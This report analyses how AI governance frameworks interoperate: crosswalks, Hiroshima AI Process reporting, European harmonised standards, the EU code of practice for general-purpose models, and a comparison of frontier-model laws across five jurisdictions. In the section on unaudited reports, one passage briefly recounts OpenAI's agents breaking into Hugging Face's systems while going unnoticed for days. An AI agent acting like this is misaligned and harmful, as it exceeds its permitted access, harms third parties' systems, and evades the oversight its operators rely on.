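A crosswalk matches the parts of one framework to those of another, showing an organisation where work it has done for one might also count towards the other. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists about a dozen for its AI Risk Management Framework, covering guidance from Japan, Singapore and South Korea as well as several ISO/IEC standards. Japan's AI safety institute did its crosswalk in two stages, matching terminology first and concepts five months later.

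NIST and the Japanese and Singaporean authorities wrote some of the crosswalks on NIST's list, so Faveri and colleagues' claim that no official or authoritative crosswalks exist seems too strong. But NIST warns that listing a crosswalk implies neither endorsement nor full coverage, and none of them lets a company treat compliance with one framework as compliance with another.

A crosswalk can lose much of what a requirement covers, such as a developer's duty to assess whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The table compares how this duty appears in the Hiroshima reporting framework, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Microsoft matched the NIST framework to ISO/IEC 42001. The Hiroshima wording is from a sample report that the OECD (2025) published for the first version of the questionnaire.

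| Framework | Relevant heading or wording | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, first version | "Risk identification and evaluation" | Explains publicly how it defines and classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks" |
| NIST, Map 5.1 | "Likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact" | Documents how likely and how large each impact is |
| ISO/IEC 42001, matched to Map 5.1 | "AI risk assessment"; "AI system impact assessment process" | Runs a process for assessing risks and impacts |
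| NIST, Measure 2.6 | "evaluated regularly for safety risks" | Tests the system and shows that the remaining risk is within its own tolerance |
| ISO/IEC 42001, matched to Measure 2.6 | "AI risk assessment", plus headings on verification, monitoring and event logs | Assesses risks, checks the system and keeps records |

The G7's code of conduct lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the table refers only to risks and impacts in general, so an organisation could satisfy every row without considering weapons. NIST's separate profile for generative AI does cover them, but Microsoft matched only NIST's general framework to the ISO standard.

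Assessing the risk of a rare attack with no precedent also takes a different kind of evidence. Under Map 5.1, organisations estimate impacts from expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, outside feedback or other data. Most of these sources would contain almost no information about such an attack. A developer would have to bring in specialists and test how much the model helped them. The matched headings don't specifically require this test.

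NIST's Measure 2.6 loses the most content when matched to ISO headings. It requires an organisation to show that its system is safe and can fail safely. The corresponding ISO headings cover processes and records, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to an organisation's management system, not to a particular model. A company could therefore have excellent documented processes and still have a model that gives dangerous answers. Neither framework sets a limit on acceptable risk that a regulator in another country could apply.

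Some of the matches are also debatable. The ISO standard has a heading on "Assessing societal impacts of AI systems", but Microsoft did not match it to Map 5.1, even though a biological attack would mostly harm people who had never used the model. The crosswalk has clerical errors too. It gives the same ISO section two different titles, and it follows the final draft of the standard, not the published version.

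Crosswalks also go out of date. One on NIST's list, from January 2023, still covers the proposed version of the EU's AI Act. NIST is also revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Any country that matched its rules to those passages will need to check them again.

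A better crosswalk would state how close each match is. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) does this for ISO/IEC 42001, using a NIST method that labels the type of each relationship and allows for "no relationship". A regulator could see at once from these labels that a risk assessment covers only part of a duty to demonstrate safety. A crosswalk without labels is still useful for finding documents a company already has, but someone then has to read them.

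### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Common reporting goes further than matching documents that organisations wrote for other purposes, because they all answer the same questions. The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, as generative AI was spreading quickly. By December, ministers had adopted principles for everyone involved in AI and a code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. The code lists 11 actions, including finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly, helping people recognise AI-generated content and developing technical standards.

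Governments could not tell whether anyone followed the code. In March 2024, G7 ministers promised a monitoring mechanism in their Trento Declaration, and the OECD developed a questionnaire. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested the questionnaire that summer, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD opened it to all eligible organisations on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

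The first version had 39 questions in seven sections:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages risks and information security;
- what it publishes about its advanced systems;
- how it governs itself and handles incidents;
- how it tells people that content comes from AI;
- what safety research it does or funds;
- how it tries to benefit people and society.

Organisations could write as much or as little as they liked, and could describe either a single model or the whole company.

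#### Who reported

Thirteen companies promised to take part in the OECD's reporting framework when it launched, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). The OECD had published 19 reports by May 2025 and 24 by late November. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that nine of the 24 reporting organisations were Japanese and seven were American. Canada and Germany had two each, while Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. No organisation from Britain, France or Italy, which are also G7 members, had reported. Eighteen of the 24 were large organisations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to report, according to the OECD (2025).

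Interest then slowed. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* gives a total of 25 reports on 4 May 2026, only one more than in November.

The eligibility rules also keep some organisations out. An organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that follows the OECD's AI recommendation. Bogen and colleagues found that this requirement excluded organisations in 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process. One is Kenya, which helps design tests in the Network, but Kenyan companies could not file a report.

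#### What the first cycle showed

The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an early summary of the first 19 reports, found that every participant described several layers of protection, such as secure testing environments, internal procedures and monitoring. More organisations were using AI to test other AI. Large companies often focused on risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones focused more on risks in their own sector.

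The same summary found weaker areas. Companies that sell to consumers often published details of their models, but those that sell to other businesses tended to share them privately with clients. Disclosure of training data was inconsistent. Only a few large companies had made much progress with technical marks that identify AI-generated content. In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito later analysed 20 reports in more detail for the OECD.

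Bogen and colleagues instead looked at whether outsiders could use the reports. They read all 24, surveyed 110 people and interviewed people who had designed the framework or worked for AI companies. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations wrote about company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one focused on a model. A customer comparing two developers might therefore find that one described its ethics committee and the other its latest product.

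Many questions were about whether an organisation did something, so the answers seldom explained how. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny could have supplied the most detail but relied heavily on links to their own policy documents, which can change after a company files its report.

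The survey is less informative than the review of the reports. Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack, so the finding that about half knew of the framework but not its details may not hold for the wider field. Brookings's donors include some of the companies that filed reports, and one contributor has since joined Amazon's cloud business. The criticism of large developers makes it less likely that these ties softened the conclusions.

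The two accounts are compatible, but the OECD went further than its evidence in September 2025 when it announced that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The only support for this in the reports is the developers' own word. The reports do show that companies in several countries were willing to answer the same questions in public, and participants told the OECD that this had helped them clarify who was responsible for what.

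#### The 2026 revision

The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Model developers, application developers and organisations that use AI systems now focus on the questions relevant to their role. The new version covers AI agents and links to an OECD catalogue of testing tools, and the OECD designed it to be easier for small firms (OECD, 2026).

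More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it by the launch, more than twice the number that had ever reported. Many were French, including the developer Mistral AI and the Paris transport operator RATP, so the revision may fill one of the gaps in the first round. But few of them build frontier models. OpenAI and Microsoft had pledged, but Anthropic had not. It can still report without pledging.

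Sorting questions by role follows a recommendation Bogen and colleagues made in January. The new answer format is less clearly an improvement. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations answered yes or no, could add an explanation, and took three to four hours to complete the questionnaire. Yes-or-no answers are easy to compare, but if a company skips the optional explanation, its report will contain even less about how it tests a model than reports under the first version did. The OECD's next review will include the reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 and should show how many companies added explanations.

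#### What an unaudited report can prove

The OECD checks that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but it does not check whether the answers are true. The organisation attests that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. Taking part also "does not constitute compliance or equivalence with other frameworks", according to the OECD's disclaimer.

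A report therefore proves that a company made certain statements on a certain date. Journalists, customers and regulators can compare those statements with what the company does later. Once there are several years of reports, they could also see whether the company had dropped a commitment. A false statement could damage the company's reputation or expose it to legal claims. The OECD can also remove an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted contrary to its report, though someone would first have to discover this.

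A report can't prove that a safeguard works. OpenAI reported in the first round. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI didn't notice for days. Even with an honest written description of OpenAI's monitoring, a regulator would have needed a test to learn how quickly staff would detect such an attack.

The reports also can't show how the industry as a whole behaves, because organisations choose whether to take part. A developer with poor practices has a reason to stay away, but so does a careful small firm with no staff to spare. Bogen and colleagues suggested that organisations state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was and what they found. This would help regulators more than extra questions would, because regulators could give the audited parts more weight.

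### Mutual recognition and treaties

Drug regulation is a useful precedent for mutual recognition. The United States and the EU rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but each still decides for itself which drugs to approve. American officials first assessed the inspection authorities of the EU's member states one by one, which took several years.

Faveri and colleagues, who finished their research in October 2025, found no such agreements for AI. International networks already help countries trust each other's certifiers and laboratories, but governments and industry would have to extend these arrangements to AI. An Oxford workshop that Onikepe described in 2024 suggested that AI safety institutes recognise each other's certification. But the institutes mostly publish findings and don't certify models, and they can get very different results from the same scenarios, as Singapore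 and South Korea did. Until institutes can explain and reduce such gaps, a regulator that accepted a foreign pass would not know whether its own testers would have agreed.

Treaties have the greatest legal force, but a treaty may require less of developers than a narrow agreement on test results would. Twenty countries and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention by mid-June 2026. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state, so at least four more ratifications were needed, including three from member states such as Britain, Norway or Ukraine.

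Even in force, the convention would leave governments considerable choice in how they address the risks from private companies' AI. Each government must address those risks, but it can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to the companies or take other suitable measures. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would meet its obligations mainly through the AI Act. The Dutch Treaty Database records no declaration on the subject from the United States, which signed the convention in September 2024 and is home to most of the leading developers.

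The convention aims for equivalent protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but lets each country set its own rules. It contains no common test for frontier models, and a developer with a certificate from one member could not use the convention to make another member accept that certificate.

### How fragmented are the rules?

Faveri and colleagues at CEIMIA, a Montreal centre that supports the Global Partnership on AI, have made the most detailed recent case for interoperability. They first reviewed a selection of existing laws, standards and voluntary codes. They then studied four earlier efforts to make rules or technology compatible: the measurement of nanomaterials, the EU's sharing of environmental map data, telecommunications since the telegraph, and the internet. For each, they examined why people wanted compatibility, the political and commercial conditions, what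 governments or engineers did, and the results.

Their review cites earlier datasets containing more than 600 voluntary AI programmes and more than 1,400 standards on AI or related subjects. The main problem they identify is that countries classify risks in incompatible ways and use competing certification schemes. They expect small firms to suffer most, because large companies can afford lawyers and separate versions of a product. Something similar happened with mobile phones in the 1990s and early 2000s, when large firms could support two incompatible network standards but many small handset makers could not.

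These counts measure how many documents exist, but not how often they conflict. Many standards cover different subjects, and a company can ignore most voluntary codes. Two rules conflict only when obeying one makes it impossible to obey the other. In one example, Faveri and colleagues suggest that a health algorithm built to the EU's strict data rules might violate American state laws that permit wider collection of biometric data, but a company doesn't break a permissive law by collecting less than it allows. Differences like this can still add costs.

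The historical cases offer better evidence about what makes cooperation last. NanoDefine worked because laboratories could check each other's results, and EU regulators went on to use its methods. The EU's map-data law had legal force and considerable funding, but Greece and Italy kept separate systems for domestic and EU purposes. A legal duty to be compatible was not enough when officials had little reason to trust or use the common system. Denmark built the law's requirements into its national digital plans and saved money.

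Four cases can't show how often such efforts succeed, and Faveri and colleagues acknowledge that they drew mainly on Europe and North America. They did not measure the cost of complying with several countries' AI rules. Google's charitable arm paid for the research, and Google would benefit from simpler rules across borders, although they report no conflicts of interest. Their argument that fragmentation favours large companies is unflattering to Google, which is itself a large company.

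### The case against interoperability

Making rules compatible can also make them weaker. When many governments have to agree, they tend to settle on what the most reluctant one will accept, as the New Delhi summit declaration showed. Mutual recognition adds another risk, because if Country A must accept certificates from Country B, developers can avoid A's stricter law by seeking approval wherever the tests are easiest.

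According to Faveri and colleagues, OpenAI asked California in 2025 to treat companies as meeting state requirements if they complied with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or had a federal agreement with CAISI. The EU code rests on binding law, but CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so accepting one with weaker requirements than the state's would lower the standard in California.

Supporters reply that governments can agree on a minimum and remain free to add to it. Faveri and colleagues compare this to the internet, where networks share a few common protocols and decide everything else themselves. They also point out that when countries do not cooperate, companies can already choose the ones with lenient rules. The reply is convincing for shared evidence, because a strict regulator can read a foreign test report and still refuse approval. It is less convincing for mutual recognition,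 which works only if the regulator gives up some of its freedom to refuse. A sensible agreement would let a government demand extra tests or suspend recognition when it had reason to doubt the results.

Critics also worry that governments will write immature testing methods into rules that are hard to change. In the Network's joint exercise on agents, the judge models' scores differed from those of human scorers on roughly a quarter of tasks. If several countries had written that scoring method into their rules, they would all have made the same mistakes, and correcting them would have required every government to act. Companies that had paid for certification under the old method would have had a reason to resist the change.

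Faveri and colleagues argue that incompatible systems become much harder to reconcile once companies and regulators have invested in them, so they want common definitions and measurements early. But they also warn against rigid rules. To reconcile these aims, they propose that experts describe new techniques in technical reports, which are easy to replace, and that governments rely on formal standards and certification only once people broadly agree on how to assess an AI system.

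For frontier AI, this suggests that governments should first agree on what a test report must contain, with the Network's guidance as a starting point. Details such as the model version and settings will remain useful even as the tests change. A rule that names a particular benchmark or judge model should have an expiry date, so that governments have to review whether it still works.

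## How does safety research become technical standards that laws rely on?

Few laws name a particular AI test. The EU's AI Act requires companies to manage the risks of high-risk AI systems and make them accurate and robust, but leaves most of the technical detail to standards. A research method therefore reaches the law in stages. A government institute puts it into guidance, a national delegation proposes it to a standards committee, experts draft a text, national bodies vote on it, and a regulator refers to the published version. By early December 2026, only one standard was known to have completed this route under the AI Act, and it covers companies' quality management rather than model testing.

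### From a research paper to official guidance

An AI agent that completes a task once may fail at the same task the next day, so some researchers study how reliable agents are. In March 2026, a Princeton group sent its findings on reliability to CAISI, the American institute, in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*. The comment responded to CAISI's draft guide to testing language models with automated benchmarks, which covers choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and the guide is voluntary.

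The Network based its July 2026 best-practice document on NIST AI 800-2, which was still a draft at the time. UK AISI describes the two documents as complementary. NAAIMES (2026) refers evaluators to the NIST draft, a METR protocol and a paper by Rabanser and colleagues for the extra problems that arise when testing agents, including reliability.

NIST has also published AI 800-3, a guide to stating the uncertainty of a test score. It uses a statistical model that can account for some questions being harder than others. NIST tested this method on results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The joint testing exercises would have benefited from it because they used small sets of tasks that varied widely in difficulty.

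Guidance can spread within months because it is voluntary and few people have to approve it. To become a standard, it needs a sponsor on a committee. NIST's "zero drafts" are one way to find a sponsor, because they give standards bodies a text to start from.

### Who votes on a standard?

The main international committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee of a joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology. Countries vote through their national standards bodies, and researchers and companies have no vote. The participating countries first vote on whether to start a project, and several must promise to supply experts. The final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Participating countries include some outside the Network, such as China, so a method could fail in SC 42 even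 if all ten Network members support it. Approval therefore shows support well beyond the Network.

The European committee is CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, founded in June 2021. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* shows that CEN and CENELEC have members from 34 countries, including Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye. National bodies vote on the final text, and large countries' votes count for more. Under EU law, only national bodies can adopt standards requested by the European Commission, so companies can't vote on them directly.

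JTC 21 can adopt ISO/IEC standards instead of writing its own, as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* explains. But the European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, didn't meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. It told the European Ombudsman that the standard and the Act use fundamentally different concepts of risk. The Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas a management standard can also address risks to the organisation itself. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new standard.

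#### How researchers get a seat

A safety researcher who wants to help draft a European standard applies through a national standards body, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Researchers can also work through one of four EU-funded organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Several other civil society groups, including Algorithm Audit, take part. Anyone else can comment through a national body when a draft goes out for public enquiry.

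Time is probably a bigger obstacle than permission. A standard takes years of meetings, which companies can pay staff to attend. The EU-funded StandICT programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts across all digital standards, or roughly €8,000 each. That could pay for travel, but not for years of drafting. Still, such support can put someone in an influential position. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page on the StandICT site, lists one of the programme's fellows as convenor for the new quality management standard.

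Outsiders can't easily check who JTC 21's experts work for. About 200 people registered for the committee's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The European Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in reply, saying that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But the Commission holds no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so an "independent" consultant could have AI companies as clients without the public knowing.

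The complainants wanted JTC 21 to follow the stricter rules for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that those rules on conflicts of interest would exclude companies that build AI and deprive the committee of their expertise. That is a good reason not to ban such companies, but not a reason to avoid publishing who employs each expert. In its decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but urged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

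### How a standard gains legal force

EN 18286, the quality management standard, was the first to complete the procedure. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* gives the date of the original request. The later dates are from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and from Digital Policy Alert.

| Stage | Who acts | EN 18286 |
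|---|---|---|
| Request | European Commission | 22 May 2023, revised in 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21 | Until October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National bodies collect comments | From 30 October 2025 |
| Formal vote | National bodies | Closed on 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption and publication | CEN and CENELEC | July 2026 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | European Commission | 14 October 2026 |

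A standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it. EN 18286 therefore had little legal effect until October 2026, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had said in July that the standard "changes everything".

The AI Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, and Article 17 requires a company that sells it to have a quality management system. If the company follows the standard EN 18286, authorities must presume that it meets the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. They can still investigate, but the burden of proof is on them. The company can instead design its own quality management system, but it must then show that this system meets the Act.

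The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that a standard covers, and each cited standard has an annex matching its clauses to the law. Following EN 18286 does not create a presumption that the software ranks applicants accurately. JTC 21 is writing separate standards on accuracy, robustness, data, human oversight and other subjects, ten areas in all.

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, although it doesn't write the standards itself. Its reviewers check, among other things, that a standard matches the law, leaves no room for arbitrary choices and uses reproducible tests. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers without votes, partly to catch problems early. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

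### Why were the standards late?

The Commission made its first request more than a year before the AI Act became law, so the experts began work while politicians were still changing the requirements. The original deadline was 30 April 2025. In a review that February, Commission officials found problems with how detailed the drafts were, what each one covered and how they fitted together. The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 added more work. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission stressed at the Copenhagen plenary that the "long-overdue" standards were urgent.

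CEN and CENELEC had agreed on emergency measures the month before. They asked JTC 21 to let a small group of its active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned of lost consensus and "serious unintended consequences".

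The EU then postponed its own deadlines. On 7 May 2026, its institutions provisionally agreed to amend the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and rules for AI in products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* calls the reasons "operational rather than political": the standards weren't ready, and some countries had not yet designated the authorities that would enforce the rules. In the amending law, the EU also mentions the "delayed preparation of standards". The changes took effect in late July, days before the first of the original deadlines, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

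In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo argues that the EU only delayed the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems and left them in place. This seems right about the content of the rules, most of which stayed the same. But if the main problem was missing standards, the delay gave companies what they needed. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations developing AI, calls harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance with the Act.

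The extra time the EU allowed may not be enough. The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, went out for enquiry in May 2026, and iTeh Standards lists it for publication on 30 March 2027, later than CEN and CENELEC's target. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its publication. At the same pace, companies would have a cited risk management standard by about the end of June 2027, five months before the first high-risk rules apply. Another six-month delay would leave them without one when those rules begin.

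### The faster route for frontier models

The standards the Commission requested are for high-risk systems such as hiring software. They do not cover the AI Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, including frontier models. The EU used a code of practice for those duties.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began on 30 September 2024, and more than 1,000 people and organisations contributed. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, less than ten months after drafting began but past the Act's deadline of 2 May. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. National bodies did not vote, and companies could comment on drafts but not block them. A researcher could therefore get an idea into the text by persuading a handful of experts.

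The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk, and its written commitments include several practices drawn from safety research and company policies.

| Practice | What signatories commit to |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Write down how they will assess and limit severe risks |
| Risk thresholds | Decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and proceed only within those limits |
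| Dangerous-capability tests | Test for risks including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Elicitation | Try to draw out a model's full ability during tests |
| Outside evaluation | Have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with some exceptions |
| Security | Protect the model from theft |
| Incident reporting | Track serious incidents and report them to authorities |

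By August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that didn't sign must still obey the Act and show in other ways that they comply.

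Signatories can use the Code as an agreed way to show the regulator how they comply, but they get less legal protection than companies that follow a harmonised standard. The European Commission states that the presumption of conformity is "unique to harmonised standards".

Its speed also left unclear what some commitments require. In October 2026, 15 months after the Code appeared, the Commission published a report on how to interpret just one of them, Commitment 8, which covers who at a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and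 computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and adds a checklist for assigning the four responsibilities, the part of the commitment that the Commission found most needed clarification.

A standards committee might have settled some of these questions before publication. But if the EU had waited for a committee to finish, developers would probably still have no agreed way to show they were meeting duties that have applied since August 2025.

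### Can standards keep up with the tests?

EN 18286 took nearly three and a half years to go from request to citation. At the doubling rate the UN Scientific Panel cited, the length of software tasks that leading agents can complete would have grown over that period by a factor of between about 60 and more than 1,000. If a committee had chosen a suitable set of agent tasks at the start, every leading model would have passed the test by the time it was published.

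Reproducibility is a separate problem. Singapore and South Korea got very different safety results when they tested the same models on the same scenarios. A test whose results vary this much would have difficulty meeting the Commission's requirement for reproducible tests, even if a committee specified the scenarios carefully. The committee would also have to specify the software and settings, which are among the things that change fastest.

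#### Standards for the process

Committees can describe how a company should choose and run tests without naming specific ones. The draft risk management standard does this by requiring companies to identify hazards, estimate risks, test their systems, reduce the risks and keep monitoring after release. NIST took a similar approach in August 2026 with a draft four-stage method for designing evaluations. Organisations would use it to build their own tests "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

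A process standard can last for years, but it lets companies largely decide how safe their products must be. The European draft requires "objective criteria" for acceptable risk but doesn't set an acceptable level. Two companies could therefore follow it, find the same flaw in similar products and reach different decisions about whether to sell them. The draft limits this freedom somewhat with an instruction to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art.

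#### Faster documents

Standards bodies can also publish technical specifications, which need less agreement than a full standard and suit methods that are still changing. But under EU law only a full European standard can become a harmonised standard, so a technical specification can't create the presumption of conformity. The AI Act lets the European Commission write its own "common specifications", which do create that presumption. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to write any but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

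Each shortcut reduces the number of people who can object. A small drafting group works faster than a committee of 200, but it may consist mostly of people whose employers can spare them. Common specifications would shift influence from national standards bodies to Commission officials, who may know less than industry about how companies build and test AI.

#### Regular revision

Faveri and colleagues recommend developing standards in shorter cycles and having laws refer to outside standards instead of copying their text, so that governments can update the laws. A law can refer to a particular edition of a standard or to whichever edition is current. Naming one edition gives companies certainty, but that edition may become obsolete. Referring to the current edition keeps the law up to date, but a private committee can then change companies' legal duties without a vote in parliament. The EU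 cites particular editions, so the Commission has to review and cite each revision before it creates a presumption of conformity. Frequent revisions would also force companies to keep rewriting procedures and retraining staff, which small firms can least afford.

The most workable approach for frontier AI is probably a stable standard for the process, with separate guidance on the tests that institutes can revise every few months. The Code already comes close to this, because it requires state-of-the-art evaluations without fixing a list of benchmarks. The EU AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, then has to know what the state of the art is. It can learn this from other testers because it belongs to the Network. But following the guidance would not give companies a presumption of conformity, so they would be less certain whether they had done enough.

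### The British and Canadian plan

Britain and Canada want to develop standards together without first passing a shared law. They renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026, while Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was visiting London, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The original agreement dates from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the two countries' institutes to further cooperation, including on technical standards.

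In a text reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the two governments promise to work together on interoperable standards to "enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". They will also look for areas where they could later develop common international standards. They plan regular exchanges on evaluation methods and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They will share sensitive information through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

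The text includes no specific standard, committee or deadline. "Recognition" of good practices is also weaker than mutual recognition of certificates. The staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations may be more useful at first, because they would let the two institutes find out where their results differ before anyone tried to write a standard.

Elbalad News (2026) reported on 1 December that British Prime Minister Andy Burnham had asked UK AISI to work with industry on new international standards and to offer its expertise to other countries. Burnham also plans to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. A standard that Britain and Canada write together could go to SC 42, where each has one vote.

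## What happens when one developer must follow several countries' rules?

Until governments agree on common standards, a company that sells a frontier model worldwide must follow each jurisdiction's law. The EU, California, New York, South Korea and China have the most important laws. Except in China, the requirements for developers are broadly similar, but they differ in which models they cover and how soon a developer must report an incident.

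### Five sets of duties

The EU regulates general-purpose models through the AI Act and, for companies that signed it, the code of practice. California imposes its duties on developers through *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats many of California's definitions word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

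South Korea's act and the decree that fills in its details have applied since 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. China has no single AI law. It regulates generative AI services for the public through interim measures from 2023, alongside its general cybersecurity rules.

| | EU | California | New York (from January 2027) | South Korea | China |
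|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier models; heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | As California, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state | "High-performance" AI systems | Generative AI services for the public |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | 10^26 | None |
| Testing | Evaluate the model, including adversarial tests | Follow the company's own published framework | As California | Assess and reduce risks over the system's life | Security assessment before launch |
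| Disclosure | Documents for regulators and customers; public summary of training content | Public framework; public report on each new model | As California, plus a filing on ownership | Results to the science ministry | Algorithm filing with the internet regulator |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No fixed deadline in the act | Usually 4 hours for serious network incidents |

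California and New York require a large developer to publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, such as how it decides that a model has a dangerous ability and how it uses outside evaluators. Neither state prescribes a particular test, so a company with an undemanding framework could comply easily, though both prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The EU goes further by requiring developers to evaluate their models. China's assessment mostly covers content that the government forbids, so a developer could pass it and learn little about whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon.

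The penalties also differ. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $3 million for a violation after the first. The EU's maximum for these duties is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Both states also require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but can fine only large developers for failing to do so.

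### Which rules cover a model with 400 billion parameters?

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts during training. For each token of text, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. Total training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 12.5 trillion tokens, this gives

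6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.25 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the Network's pilot test, used slightly more.

This model is at three times the EU's threshold, so the AI Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. In California, New York and South Korea, the model reaches 30% of the threshold, so the duties in the table don't apply to it. China's rules apply to a model of any size if the developer offers it to the public there.

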